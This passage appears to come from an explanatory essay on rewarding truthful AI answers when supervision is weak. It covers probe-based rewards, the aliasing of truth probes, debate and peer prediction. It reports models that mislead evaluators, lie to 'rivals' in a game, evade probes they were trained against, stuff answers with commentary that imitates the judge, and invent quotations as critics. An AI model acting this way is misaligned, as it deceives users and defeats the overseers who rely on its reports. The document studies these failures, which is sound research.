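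This evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead now looks weaker than it first did, mainly because of *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the passage during training. The policy received only the opening, about a tenth of the average passage length, and in 86 to 88% of cases this did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

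They then supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original setup it had fallen, so the newer model or the reasoning step also mattered, but the passages seem to account for most of the gain.

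*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. The second reason has some force, because some raters are hurried. But the original paper described its training as standard practice without mentioning either restriction, and a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid both.

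The critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF misleads people by default. It supports the conditional form of the argument for collapse, since a reward model without the passage can judge only how an argument sounds, and supplying the passage led it to reward correct answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with people, and they tested only one of the three setups. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short, but nobody has shown how much this affected the result. The error rates in the table are still valid measurements of how those models misled those evaluators, but it is unclear how often normal training would produce such models.

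### AI judges

A reward model is an AI judge, and it can learn people's weakness for style. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier model that learned to write longer, lower-quality answers when it was trained with a reward model based on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They also cite findings that people approve flawed answers when these are assertive, flattering or long.

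Using a general-purpose language model as the judge doesn't necessarily avoid such problems. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether judges notice when someone changes their verdict. When Wu secretly swapped which of two texts people had preferred, they missed 91% of the swaps. Fifteen language models did much better as long as their earlier reasoning was still in the prompt. Without it, they missed more than half of the changes, which suggests that they had been matching text rather than reconsidering the answers. Nearly all of the models complied under explicit social pressure.

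These results measure how stable the judge's verdicts are, not whether it favours any style. They still matter for training, because giving way under pressure is a predictable weakness in a judge, and a policy can apply pressure through the wording of its answer.

Wu also trained reward models on partly corrupted preferences and used them to pick the best of several answers. With half the preferences corrupted, this worked no better than picking at random. This is expected if corruption means reversing choices at random, because reversing half of them leaves nothing to learn. The reward model's scores for the selected answers still rose as it chose from more answers, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

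AI judges may also favour writing that resembles their own. In a second experiment, on political even-handedness, Harris and colleagues used one Anthropic model to grade a model trained on text from another. They warn that the similarity between Anthropic's models may account for part of the measured improvement.

### How far the argument reaches

An obvious objection to Christiano and colleagues is that their method rejects a training strategy if it fails in any conceivable case, however unlikely. A counterexample therefore shows that the strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail. They find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. They chose the stricter standard because they fear that a method that works on systems at human level could fail soon after systems pass that level, without much warning. This is a good reason to keep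 looking for a guarantee, but a developer who wants better answers about colds can make progress without one. In the corrected reading experiment, an ordinary reward model trained on general preferences was enough to raise accuracy by 23 points.

Another reply is that truthful reporting may be easier to learn than simulating a judge. The best evidence comes from experiments by Burns and colleagues in 2023, which Harris and colleagues summarise. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes without seeing the right answers. This is probably because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and for a model that already represents the truth well, giving the true answer can be simpler than reproducing a teacher's scattered errors.

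The strong models also copied some of the mistakes. Harris and colleagues argue that training preserves an error when a simple rule describes it, and "agree with the user" is a very simple rule. This reply therefore works best against scattered errors, which do little harm anyway, and worst against sycophancy. Researchers can count corrections only where they know the right answers, so these experiments offer less reassurance about questions nobody can check.

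Christiano and colleagues also suggest improving the judgements by penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, training an AI critic to point out what they may have missed, and rechecking the few labels that influence the result unusually strongly. They estimate that if a reporter needs 10,000 examples, the judges' rate of confident mistakes must be well below one in 10,000. With a billion examples, it must be around one in a billion, which they consider achievable with enough care. Even perfect labels would only restore the tie between the two reporters, so something else would still have to favour the direct translator.

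For ordinary assistants, a better-informed judge can bring large gains even while the labels are far from perfect. The corrected reading experiment supports this, although it changed what both the policy and the reward model could see. The judge needed only the relevant document, not more wisdom or more resistance to flattery. This suggests giving raters the sources, logs and test results before asking them to be more sceptical. Another approach is to have a second system argue against the answer, which helps only if the judge can tell which side is right.

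Some questions would be hard even for an honest reporter to answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and who ask a system that represents viruses whether miasma was present at a party where ten guests fell ill. Answering "yes" would point to the real cause in the only terms these people have, but "no" would be more scientifically accurate. The report sets such cases aside and considers only questions with unambiguous answers, such as where the diamond is. Many questions people ask a chat assistant, such as who was in the wrong in a quarrel, are more like the miasma question.

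## Reading the criterion from inside the model

A judge who sees only a model's answer may mistake convincing wording for truth, so some researchers propose taking the criterion of truth from the model's internal activity. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer before predicting the next token. If some pattern in those numbers reliably accompanies false claims, a developer could penalise that pattern without relying on whether people like the answer.

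When Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on immediate satisfaction, the main change was that its claims stopped reflecting its estimated beliefs. Reading those beliefs might therefore have exposed many of the false claims.

### Fitting a probe

The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input. To fit one, a developer collects statements with known truth values, runs each through the model and records the numbers at a chosen layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

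z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here the h's are the recorded numbers, the w's are their weights and b is the constant. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but suppose a layer had only three, and the statement "Antibiotics kill viruses" produced 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5. With weights of 1, 2 and −0.4 and a constant of 0.3, z is 0.8 − 2.4 − 0.2 + 0.3 = −1.5, so the probe gives the statement an 18% chance of being true.

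Fitting can start with every weight at zero, which gives every statement 50%. An algorithm then repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to (label − P) × h, where the label is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If a true statement gets only 30%, the weights on its positive numbers rise and those on its negative numbers fall, so its next reading is higher. Fitting doesn't change the language model.

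With so many weights, a probe can match a few hundred labels by coincidence. Developers therefore discourage large weights and test the probe on statements not used to train it. The usual test score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is an exactly backwards ranking.

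Somebody still has to supply the labels, but a probe may extend them with little extra work to claims that nobody has checked.

### Turning a reading into a reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma‑3‑12B, an open-weight Google model, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

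They first built an answer key. Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable details, such as names, dates and citations, and looked each one up on the web twice. If the two checks disagreed, the researchers marked the claim as undecided. Of nearly 5 million claims, 65% had support, 23% did not and 12% were undecided. A typical answer contained about 15 unsupported claims.

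The researchers then fitted two probes to find such claims from the model's activity. One marks which words belong to a claim, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported. Both are more elaborate than a linear probe because they can weigh some words more heavily than others. The second had an AUROC of 0.94 on answers it was not fitted on.

When this probe flags a claim, the model receives a new prompt to keep, withdraw or correct it. The untrained model did this badly. Gemini judged that only 15% of the model's attempted corrections of unsupported claims fixed the error, although 69% of its withdrawals were sound. Prasad and colleagues used more than 600,000 of Gemini's verdicts to fit two further probes, which estimate the probability that a correction or withdrawal is good.

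Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of questions.
2. The first two probes flag claims that have at least a 0.7 probability of being unsupported.
3. The policy writes 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim.
4. The original model checks whether each repair is readable and specific. An unreadable repair earns −0.2 and a vague one earns 0.
5. The matching repair probe scores the rest, and the result, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, is the reward. Withdrawals are easier than corrections, so their rewards are scaled down and adjusted to keep them near 40% of the total.
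6. Repairs that score above their group's average become more likely, with a penalty on how far the policy moves.

The probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches for the same number of repairs would have cost about $344,000.

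### What the training changed

The headline result, a 58% reduction in unsupported claims, is for the whole system, in which the probes scan each answer as the policy writes it, choose one of 32 repairs for each flagged claim and insert it into the text. The reduction has three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer unsupported claims on its own | 10 |
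| The policy makes fewer of them after a repair appears in its answer | 35 |
| Repairs resolve unsupported claims, less the damage they do | 13 |

Without the probes, the trained policy gives only the first part of the reduction, from about 17.5 unsupported claims per answer to 15.8. The untrained model, with the same probes and one repair per claim, achieved a reduction of about 31%. Training and the choice among 32 repairs therefore account for a little under half of the headline reduction. Prasad and colleagues also tried imitating the graded repairs directly, in a single run, and got a reduction of 39%.

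The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less. Gemini chose its answers over the original model's 50.9% of the time. Its scores stayed within a point of the original model's on nine of ten standard tests, but fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on the tenth, MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

The loss of true claims is more serious. The probes wrongly flag about one true claim per answer. The untrained model kept 38% of these when it inserted repairs as it wrote, but the trained policy kept almost none. The reward probably explains this. The published rules give nothing for keeping a claim, but any readable and specific correction earns at least 0.1, even if the original claim was right. The 58% figure already counts this damage against the system, but a policy that gives up a true claim whenever someone questions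 it has a fault very close to sycophancy.

In about 3% of answers, a bad repair disrupted the rest of the answer. In one answer about a Supreme Court case, the policy correctly withdrew a detail about a raid on a logging operation, then wrote that it had never heard of the case, and then alternated between discussing the case and denying any knowledge of it.

The probes worked about as well on the trained policy as on the original model. The flagging probes caught 62% of unsupported claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained policy's. The repair probes chose equally good repairs whether they read the frozen copy or the trained policy. But Gemini both labelled the probes' data and graded the results. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which should catch common errors, but the probes could still learn a rarer mistake that Gemini makes consistently,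 and Gemini could then miss it when grading.

They also argue that the activity contains information that the model can't put into words. The original model wrote 256 repairs for each claim. When it chose among them by grading them in writing, the chosen repairs resolved 22% of the unsupported claims that the probes had caught. When the probes were used to choose from the same repairs, 34% were resolved. However, the probes had been trained on Gemini's verdicts and the model grading its own work had not, so some of the gap may come from that training.

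### Truth or the expected answer

Prasad and colleagues fitted the repair probes only to repairs of unsupported claims. The data included no cases where the claim should have been left alone, so the probes could not learn from it to detect such cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a similar gap can make a truth probe measure something other than truth.

The experiment is a game in which a prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. A speaker then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The table shows the four cases, with made-up readings from a probe that a developer fitted only to conversations with allies.

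| Speaker | True value | Prescribed answer | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

In the ally rows, the true value and the prescribed answer are identical. A developer training a probe for truth would use the same activity and labels as one training a probe for the prescribed answer, and would get the same weights. The data therefore don't determine which of the two the probe reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

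In the rival rows, the probe gives 0.2 to the case with a true value of 1 and 0.8 to the other case. A truth probe should rank the first case higher, so this probe's AUROC for truth is 0. A probe for the prescribed answer should rank the second case higher, as this one does, so its AUROC for that label is 1.

The scores for truth and for the prescribed answer always sum to one because of how the rival cases are labelled, whatever the model has learned. When two rival cases have different true values, their prescribed answers differ in the opposite direction, so a ranking that is correct for one label is wrong for the other. A tie counts as half for both. If the probe ranks 30% of such pairs correctly for truth, it therefore ranks 70% correctly for the prescribed answer.

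Jayabahu trained Gemma‑2‑9B with rewards for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted to allies had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival cases across three training runs. This is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, so the layer still held information about the truth. If that information were missing, the score should be near 0.5. A probe fitted to allies and rivals together, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activity.

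The additional data needed are conversations with rivals, because the two labels differ there. Jayabahu also changed the code for the answer in every trial, for example "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, so that a probe could not succeed by reading which letter the model was about to write. The result shows that the truth was still readable. However, the mixed probe had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

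Aliasing makes it unclear what a probe reads, but the probe does not always read the prescribed answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the true value, probes fitted to allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In another test, two probes for the same model and prompt both scored perfectly on unseen conversations with allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. More testing on allies could not have shown a developer which probe to trust.

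Suppose a developer builds a reward from a truth probe fitted to ordinary factual questions, where the true answer is also the one the user expects. A user with a cold asks for confirmation that antibiotics will help. If the probe has learned to detect the expected answer instead of the true one, the reward will favour flattery, even though no human rated the response. The developer's data would have the same gap as in the guarded diamond case, where the direct translator and the human simulator fit the data equally well. To close it, the developer needs labelled prompts in which the user hopes for something false.

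Nearly a quarter of the model's claims in *Features as Rewards* were unsupported, so the data separate truth from what the model asserted. But the questions mostly ask for information and don't push the model to accept a misconception, so the results are weak evidence about sycophancy, which Prasad and colleagues name as a subject for future work.

Aliasing also limits what a developer can learn from a model that has not yet been caught deceiving anyone, because fitting the mixed probe requires labelled examples of deception. Jayabahu offers no way to identify a truth probe without such examples.

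### Belief, fact and use

Even a probe fitted on ideal data measures the model's activity, so it can track a fact only through the model's belief about it. Suppose an employer repeals a workplace policy after a model's training has ended. The claim that the policy is still in force becomes false, but the model's activity and the probe's reading stay the same. For that claim, the probe fails the test borrowed from Nozick. It can pass for older facts. If antibiotics did cure colds, medical texts would report it, and a model trained on those texts would probably respond differently to the claim.

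This makes a probe more useful against some falsehoods than others. It may detect uncertainty when a model invents a stranger's birthday, or a conflict when a model flatters a user by contradicting its own estimate of the facts. It protects much less against a misconception the model absorbed from its training text, because the model's internal activity may look the same as it does for a true belief. Some of the 39% of unsupported claims that the flagging probes missed may be such misconceptions, though Prasad and colleagues did not count them separately.

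A probe can also read a fact that the model does not act on. In Jayabahu's game the prompt states the secret value, so a probe may score perfectly only because the model's activity still contains a copy of the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu had the model work out the value from a comparison, such as which of two queues was longer. A mixed probe then did no better than chance up to layer 16, after which its score rose to 1.000. When the prompt stated the value, the probe could read it by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, although the models deceived rivals much less reliably in the comparison version.

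Jayabahu also pushed the model's activity in the direction that the mixed probe reads as "the value is 1". This might have changed the lying model's answers if the model used that information in the ordinary way, but it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. A larger push in another model had much more effect, but it may have favoured the answer "1" whether or not that was true. A score of 1.000 therefore shows that a probe can decode the truth, but not whether the model uses it.

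The lying model also shows why a reward should not depend on internal truth alone. Its activity contained the right value in every run, even though every answer it gave to a rival was false, so such a reward would have given it the maximum score. A useful reward has to compare the internal reading with what the model says, as a probe does when it reads the activity on a particular claim.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) build a training method on the difference between the information a model represents and the information it uses. In their example, a system that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but its decision should not change if only the gender changes. The method estimates how strongly the decision depends on the unwanted information and penalises that dependence.

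They applied it to OLMo 3, an open language model that had become more sycophantic during training on preferred and rejected answers. A language model judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the data, and removing suspicious examples helped only slightly. Penalising the model's reliance on an internal direction associated with sycophancy kept sycophancy at about its level before this training, while preserving most of the training's benefits. The test counted how often the model changed an answer after the user said it was wrong, so a justified change would also count as sycophancy. Like the agreement detector, the penalty can't distinguish correct agreement from mistaken agreement.

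### Keeping some measurements out of the reward

Training a model against a detector can teach it to evade the detector rather than to be honest. Developers who use a probe as a reward therefore risk losing it as a check on honesty.

Libon and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. In their experiments on harmful requests, models trained against fixed probes soon scored almost perfectly on those probes but still complied with many of the requests. Anyone who monitored only those probes would have thought the training had worked. The A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update misled OpenAI in a similar way.

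The main argument for leaving some measurements out of the reward is that a measurement training never pushes upwards can still reveal that something has gone wrong. The same applies to a model's written reasoning, which is more informative to a monitor if training has not rewarded it for looking good. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on such internal evidence "the most forbidden technique". Neel Nanda, who researches the internal workings of models, argued in February 2026 that it is reasonable to research how to do it.

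A complete ban would rule out the gains that Libon and colleagues found in the second half of their experiments. When they kept updating the probes during training, harmful compliance fell substantially. In separate experiments on honesty, training against updated probes raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little or no loss of general ability. The score measures whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, so a model whose stated belief is that antibiotics work for colds can score well while recommending them. Newly fitted probes could still detect dishonesty after training, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

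That last result is encouraging, but a newly fitted probe is not the one used in training, and fitting it requires labelled examples. Fel and colleagues found a similar difference in their sycophancy experiment, where the AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931 while that of a new probe remained perfect. A developer who kept using the original direction would have had a slightly worse monitor without knowing it. Both experiments also used modest amounts of training on fairly small models, and Libon and colleagues leave open what would happen under stronger optimisation.

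A sensible compromise is to use the cheap signal for training and keep an expensive one for checking. At the prices in *Features as Rewards*, $3,800, the amount spent on probe rewards, would buy about 109,000 web searches, enough to check roughly 1% of the repairs written in 300 steps of training. This check would not depend on the model's internal activity. It would work better with a checker other than Gemini, whose mistakes the probes may share. Developers lose little by this compromise when they have several independent signals. When a probe is the only affordable evidence about a harmful falsehood, keeping it out of training may leave the falsehood in place, so training on the probe is easier to justify.

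Leaving a measurement out of the reward doesn't fully protect it from optimisation either. A developer who trains twenty versions of an assistant and releases the one that scores best on a held-out measurement is applying best-of-N selection to that measurement. Using the measurement only to reject versions that fall below a fixed limit applies less pressure, unless the developer keeps retraining until one passes.

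## Scoring answers against opponents and independent reports

A developer who can't look up an answer and doesn't trust a reading of the model's internal activity can still compare what several systems say about the same question. In debate, two systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. In peer prediction, nobody judges the answers, and a system earns a reward when its report helps predict other systems' reports.

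### The case for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to argue in front of a human judge in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. After training, developers can use the answers without running debates.

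In their example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may have changed with every statement, and the debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change it. If both sides argue well, the judge can decide the whole question by assessing a claim about passports, without anyone having to list everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali.

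Debate could also expose statements that are true but misleading, which an answer key can miss. If Alice tells the user with the cold that many people who take antibiotics feel better within a week, Bob can point out that people who take nothing also feel better in that time.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 170, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, Alice does the same for the two halves of that range, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime.

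Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect play, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. They call the result an analogy, since real systems don't play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

The prime-number debate works only if Bob knows which half is false, and for harder problems the honest side might need an impractical amount of computation to find out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that the honest side can win in a manageable number of steps, even against a liar who can use exponentially more. A persuasive argument can also be too complicated for the judge to evaluate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako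 and Goyal, 2026), a 2025 variant called prover-estimator debate aims to reduce that risk.

A protocol can help only if the judge gets the deciding fact in a form that can't be faked. Irving and colleagues give the example of arguing about whether a coin is heads or tails, which is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

### Experiments with weaker judges

In the 2018 paper's one small experiment, two systems argued about a handwritten digit by revealing a few of its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

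The best-known results with language come from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024). In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, they had models debate questions about a passage that the judge could not see. Language-model judges answered 76% of questions correctly with debate and 48% without it. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, a result hoped for in the 2018 proposal.

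A judge without debate could not see the hidden passage, so some of the gain came from the debaters passing on its evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers chose at random whether the consultant defended the right or the wrong answer. But half of those consultants were arguing for something false, so consultancy was a weak comparison. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, note in their review of this work that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

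About half of the human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment began with a false belief about the topic, which makes it the experiment closest to the case of the user with the cold. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The table shows these results beside those from 2024.

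| Experiment | Judge | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden passage | Language models | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden passage | People | 60% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues, no hidden evidence | People | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues, no hidden evidence | GPT‑5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues, no hidden evidence | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

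The improvement among people was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and one-sided advice produced no improvement. The exact percentages fit a rise from 38 to 53 correct judges out of 92. But 53 out of 92 is only 58%, and guessing, which would average 50%, could plausibly produce that result. The evidence that debate moved people away from a false belief is therefore stronger than the evidence that it moved them to the truth. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be chance (p = 0.068).

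Elasky and colleagues looked for what separates the successes from the failures, using programming and logic problems with known answers. One model proposed a solution, and a second criticised it or agreed with it. The judge could see the problem and the solution. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

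The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions, a rate that fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This error matters most in a reward because it trains the policy to give flawed answers. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single independent critique would have worked about as well with less compute. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

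Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two systems work through their disagreement together. For one pair of models, the collaborative protocol beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did slightly worse with two stronger judges.

### Training against a critic

These experiments used models that were already trained. Training is a harder test because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

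In the version without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that imitated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if the solver won six votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

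Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer with the critic. That matters more in practice, since a developer without the true answers can't tell when the peak has passed.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also prevented it from explaining subtle errors properly. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply partly made up for this.

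One side experiment counts against the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The researchers trained the critic to persuade the judge of the true verdict, whatever it was. The critic made slow progress, although a separate test showed that it could learn to recognise correct solutions. It evidently needed more than knowledge of the truth to convince this judge. Mathematics is also a favourable subject for debate. Kenton and colleagues warn that where nothing can be verified, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from sycophantic or merely plausible ones.

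### Paying for what reports reveal about each other

Peer prediction scores answers without a judge, so it avoids the problem of a judge who likes the wrong things. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains the idea with academic reviewing. Honest reviewers should tend to praise a good paper, and their reports will match because the paper's quality influenced all of them. Payments based on this connection can reward honesty without anyone knowing how good the paper is.

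Suppose two systems answer yes or no to the same 1,000 factual questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Rewarding plain agreement won't work, because both could answer "yes" every time and agree perfectly. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a better rule in 2013, which Shnayder and colleagues later generalised. As Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe it, the rule subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

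payment = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

The second term compares, for example, one system's answer to question 12 with the other's answer to question 57. If both systems answer honestly and agree 80% of the time, they earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If both always answer "yes", they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If one always lies and the other answers honestly, they agree 20% of the time and the lying system earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

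*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) gives a general reason why honest reports score well. Payments of this kind measure mutual information, which is how much one set of reports reveals about another, and distorting a report can lose information but can't add any. Reversing every answer loses none, so if both systems do it, they still agree 80% of the time and still earn 0.3. A developer therefore needs a few known answers to tell whether the reports are reversed.

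The usual theory also assumes that a reporter can pass on everything it has observed. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that most of the stable outcomes of several well-known rules disappear when people have graded evidence but can report only "yes" or "no". For example, suppose a peer answers "yes" to 20% of all questions, and the evidence on one question raises the chance that the peer will answer "yes" to 40%. A "yes" is then more likely than usual to match the peer's answer, so the rule favours "yes" even if the reporter thinks "no" is more likely to be true. Language models have graded evidence about almost everything. Frongillo and colleagues use their analysis to design a more robust rule.

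### A shared cue

The rule fails when reporters can agree on something more easily than on the truth. For example, each question might come with a hint about what the user would like to hear, which points to "yes" half the time and is unrelated to the facts. Two systems that both follow the hint agree on every question and score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than they would score by answering honestly.

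| | Peer is honest | Peer follows the cue | Peer always answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the cue | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always answers "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system does best by matching its peer, whether the peer is honest or follows the cue. If both follow the cue and only one switches to honesty, the one that switches loses 0.5.

The result of training may therefore depend on the model's starting point. If the peer answers honestly on a fraction x of questions and follows the cue on the rest, answering honestly scores 0.3x and following the cue scores 0.5(1 − x), so honesty scores higher only when x is above 62.5%. Ordinary RLHF could leave a model below that level on questions where users hope for a particular answer.

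Gao and colleagues prove that a payment rule can't guarantee that truthful reports earn more than reports based on an irrelevant cue if it uses only the reports and is designed without knowing how the evidence behaves. If the rule pays more for the truth in one setting, it pays more for the cue in another setting where the useful evidence and the cue have swapped statistical patterns. In their example, students who grade each other's essays could all glance at them and mark by length or grammar, which also saves them the trouble of reading.

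Their fix is to compare some reports with those of a trusted marker, such as a teaching assistant. Surprisingly, they find that the teacher needs fewer checks to encourage honest marking if she drops peer prediction and gives a flat reward for unchecked essays. Suppose honest marks agree with the assistant's 80% of the time, the teacher uses the same rule to reward checked marks, and careful reading takes effort worth 0.03 points to a student. If the teacher checks a fraction p of the essays and gives a flat reward for the rest, a careful student gains 0.3p − 0.03 compared with one who follows the cue, so careful marking is worthwhile once p exceeds 10%. If she uses peer prediction for the unchecked essays, the students as a group do better by being honest only when 0.3 − 0.03 exceeds 0.5(1 − p), which requires checking more than 46%.

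This result covers incentives but not the speed of learning. A policy that receives a flat reward on nine questions out of ten learns nothing from those nine, whereas it could learn something about every question from peers' reports. Still, the result means that a developer who can check a modest sample of answers shouldn't assume that rewarding agreement on the rest will help.

### The Bayesian truth serum

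Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks each person for two things: their own answer, and the share of people they expect to give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the shares, just as a proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence.

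Suppose 30% of people say that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, and the average prediction was 20%. Each of them scores ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. The other 70% say that antibiotics help, against a predicted 80%, and each scores ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The minority scores higher, which could not happen if people were scored only on how many others gave the same answer. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone who holds a view expects it to be more common than other people will predict. This gives them a reason to answer sincerely.

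The serum rewards sincere opinions, which can be wrong. If 30% of people believed in a useless herbal cure and the rest thought almost nobody used it, that belief would score well. Gao and colleagues note that Prelec's original version guarantees an honest outcome only with an infinite number of people. Later versions work with as few as three, but they still have the shared-cue problem.

### Tests with language models

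Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. One model's answer is the source, another's is the target, and a third model, the "expert", predicts the target. The source earns

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If reading the source raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 20% to 60%, the source earns ln 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses 0.69. The expert can be small because it only predicts answers and doesn't judge whether they are true.

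The researchers first damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each pair. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with an expert model of only 0.135 billion parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well.

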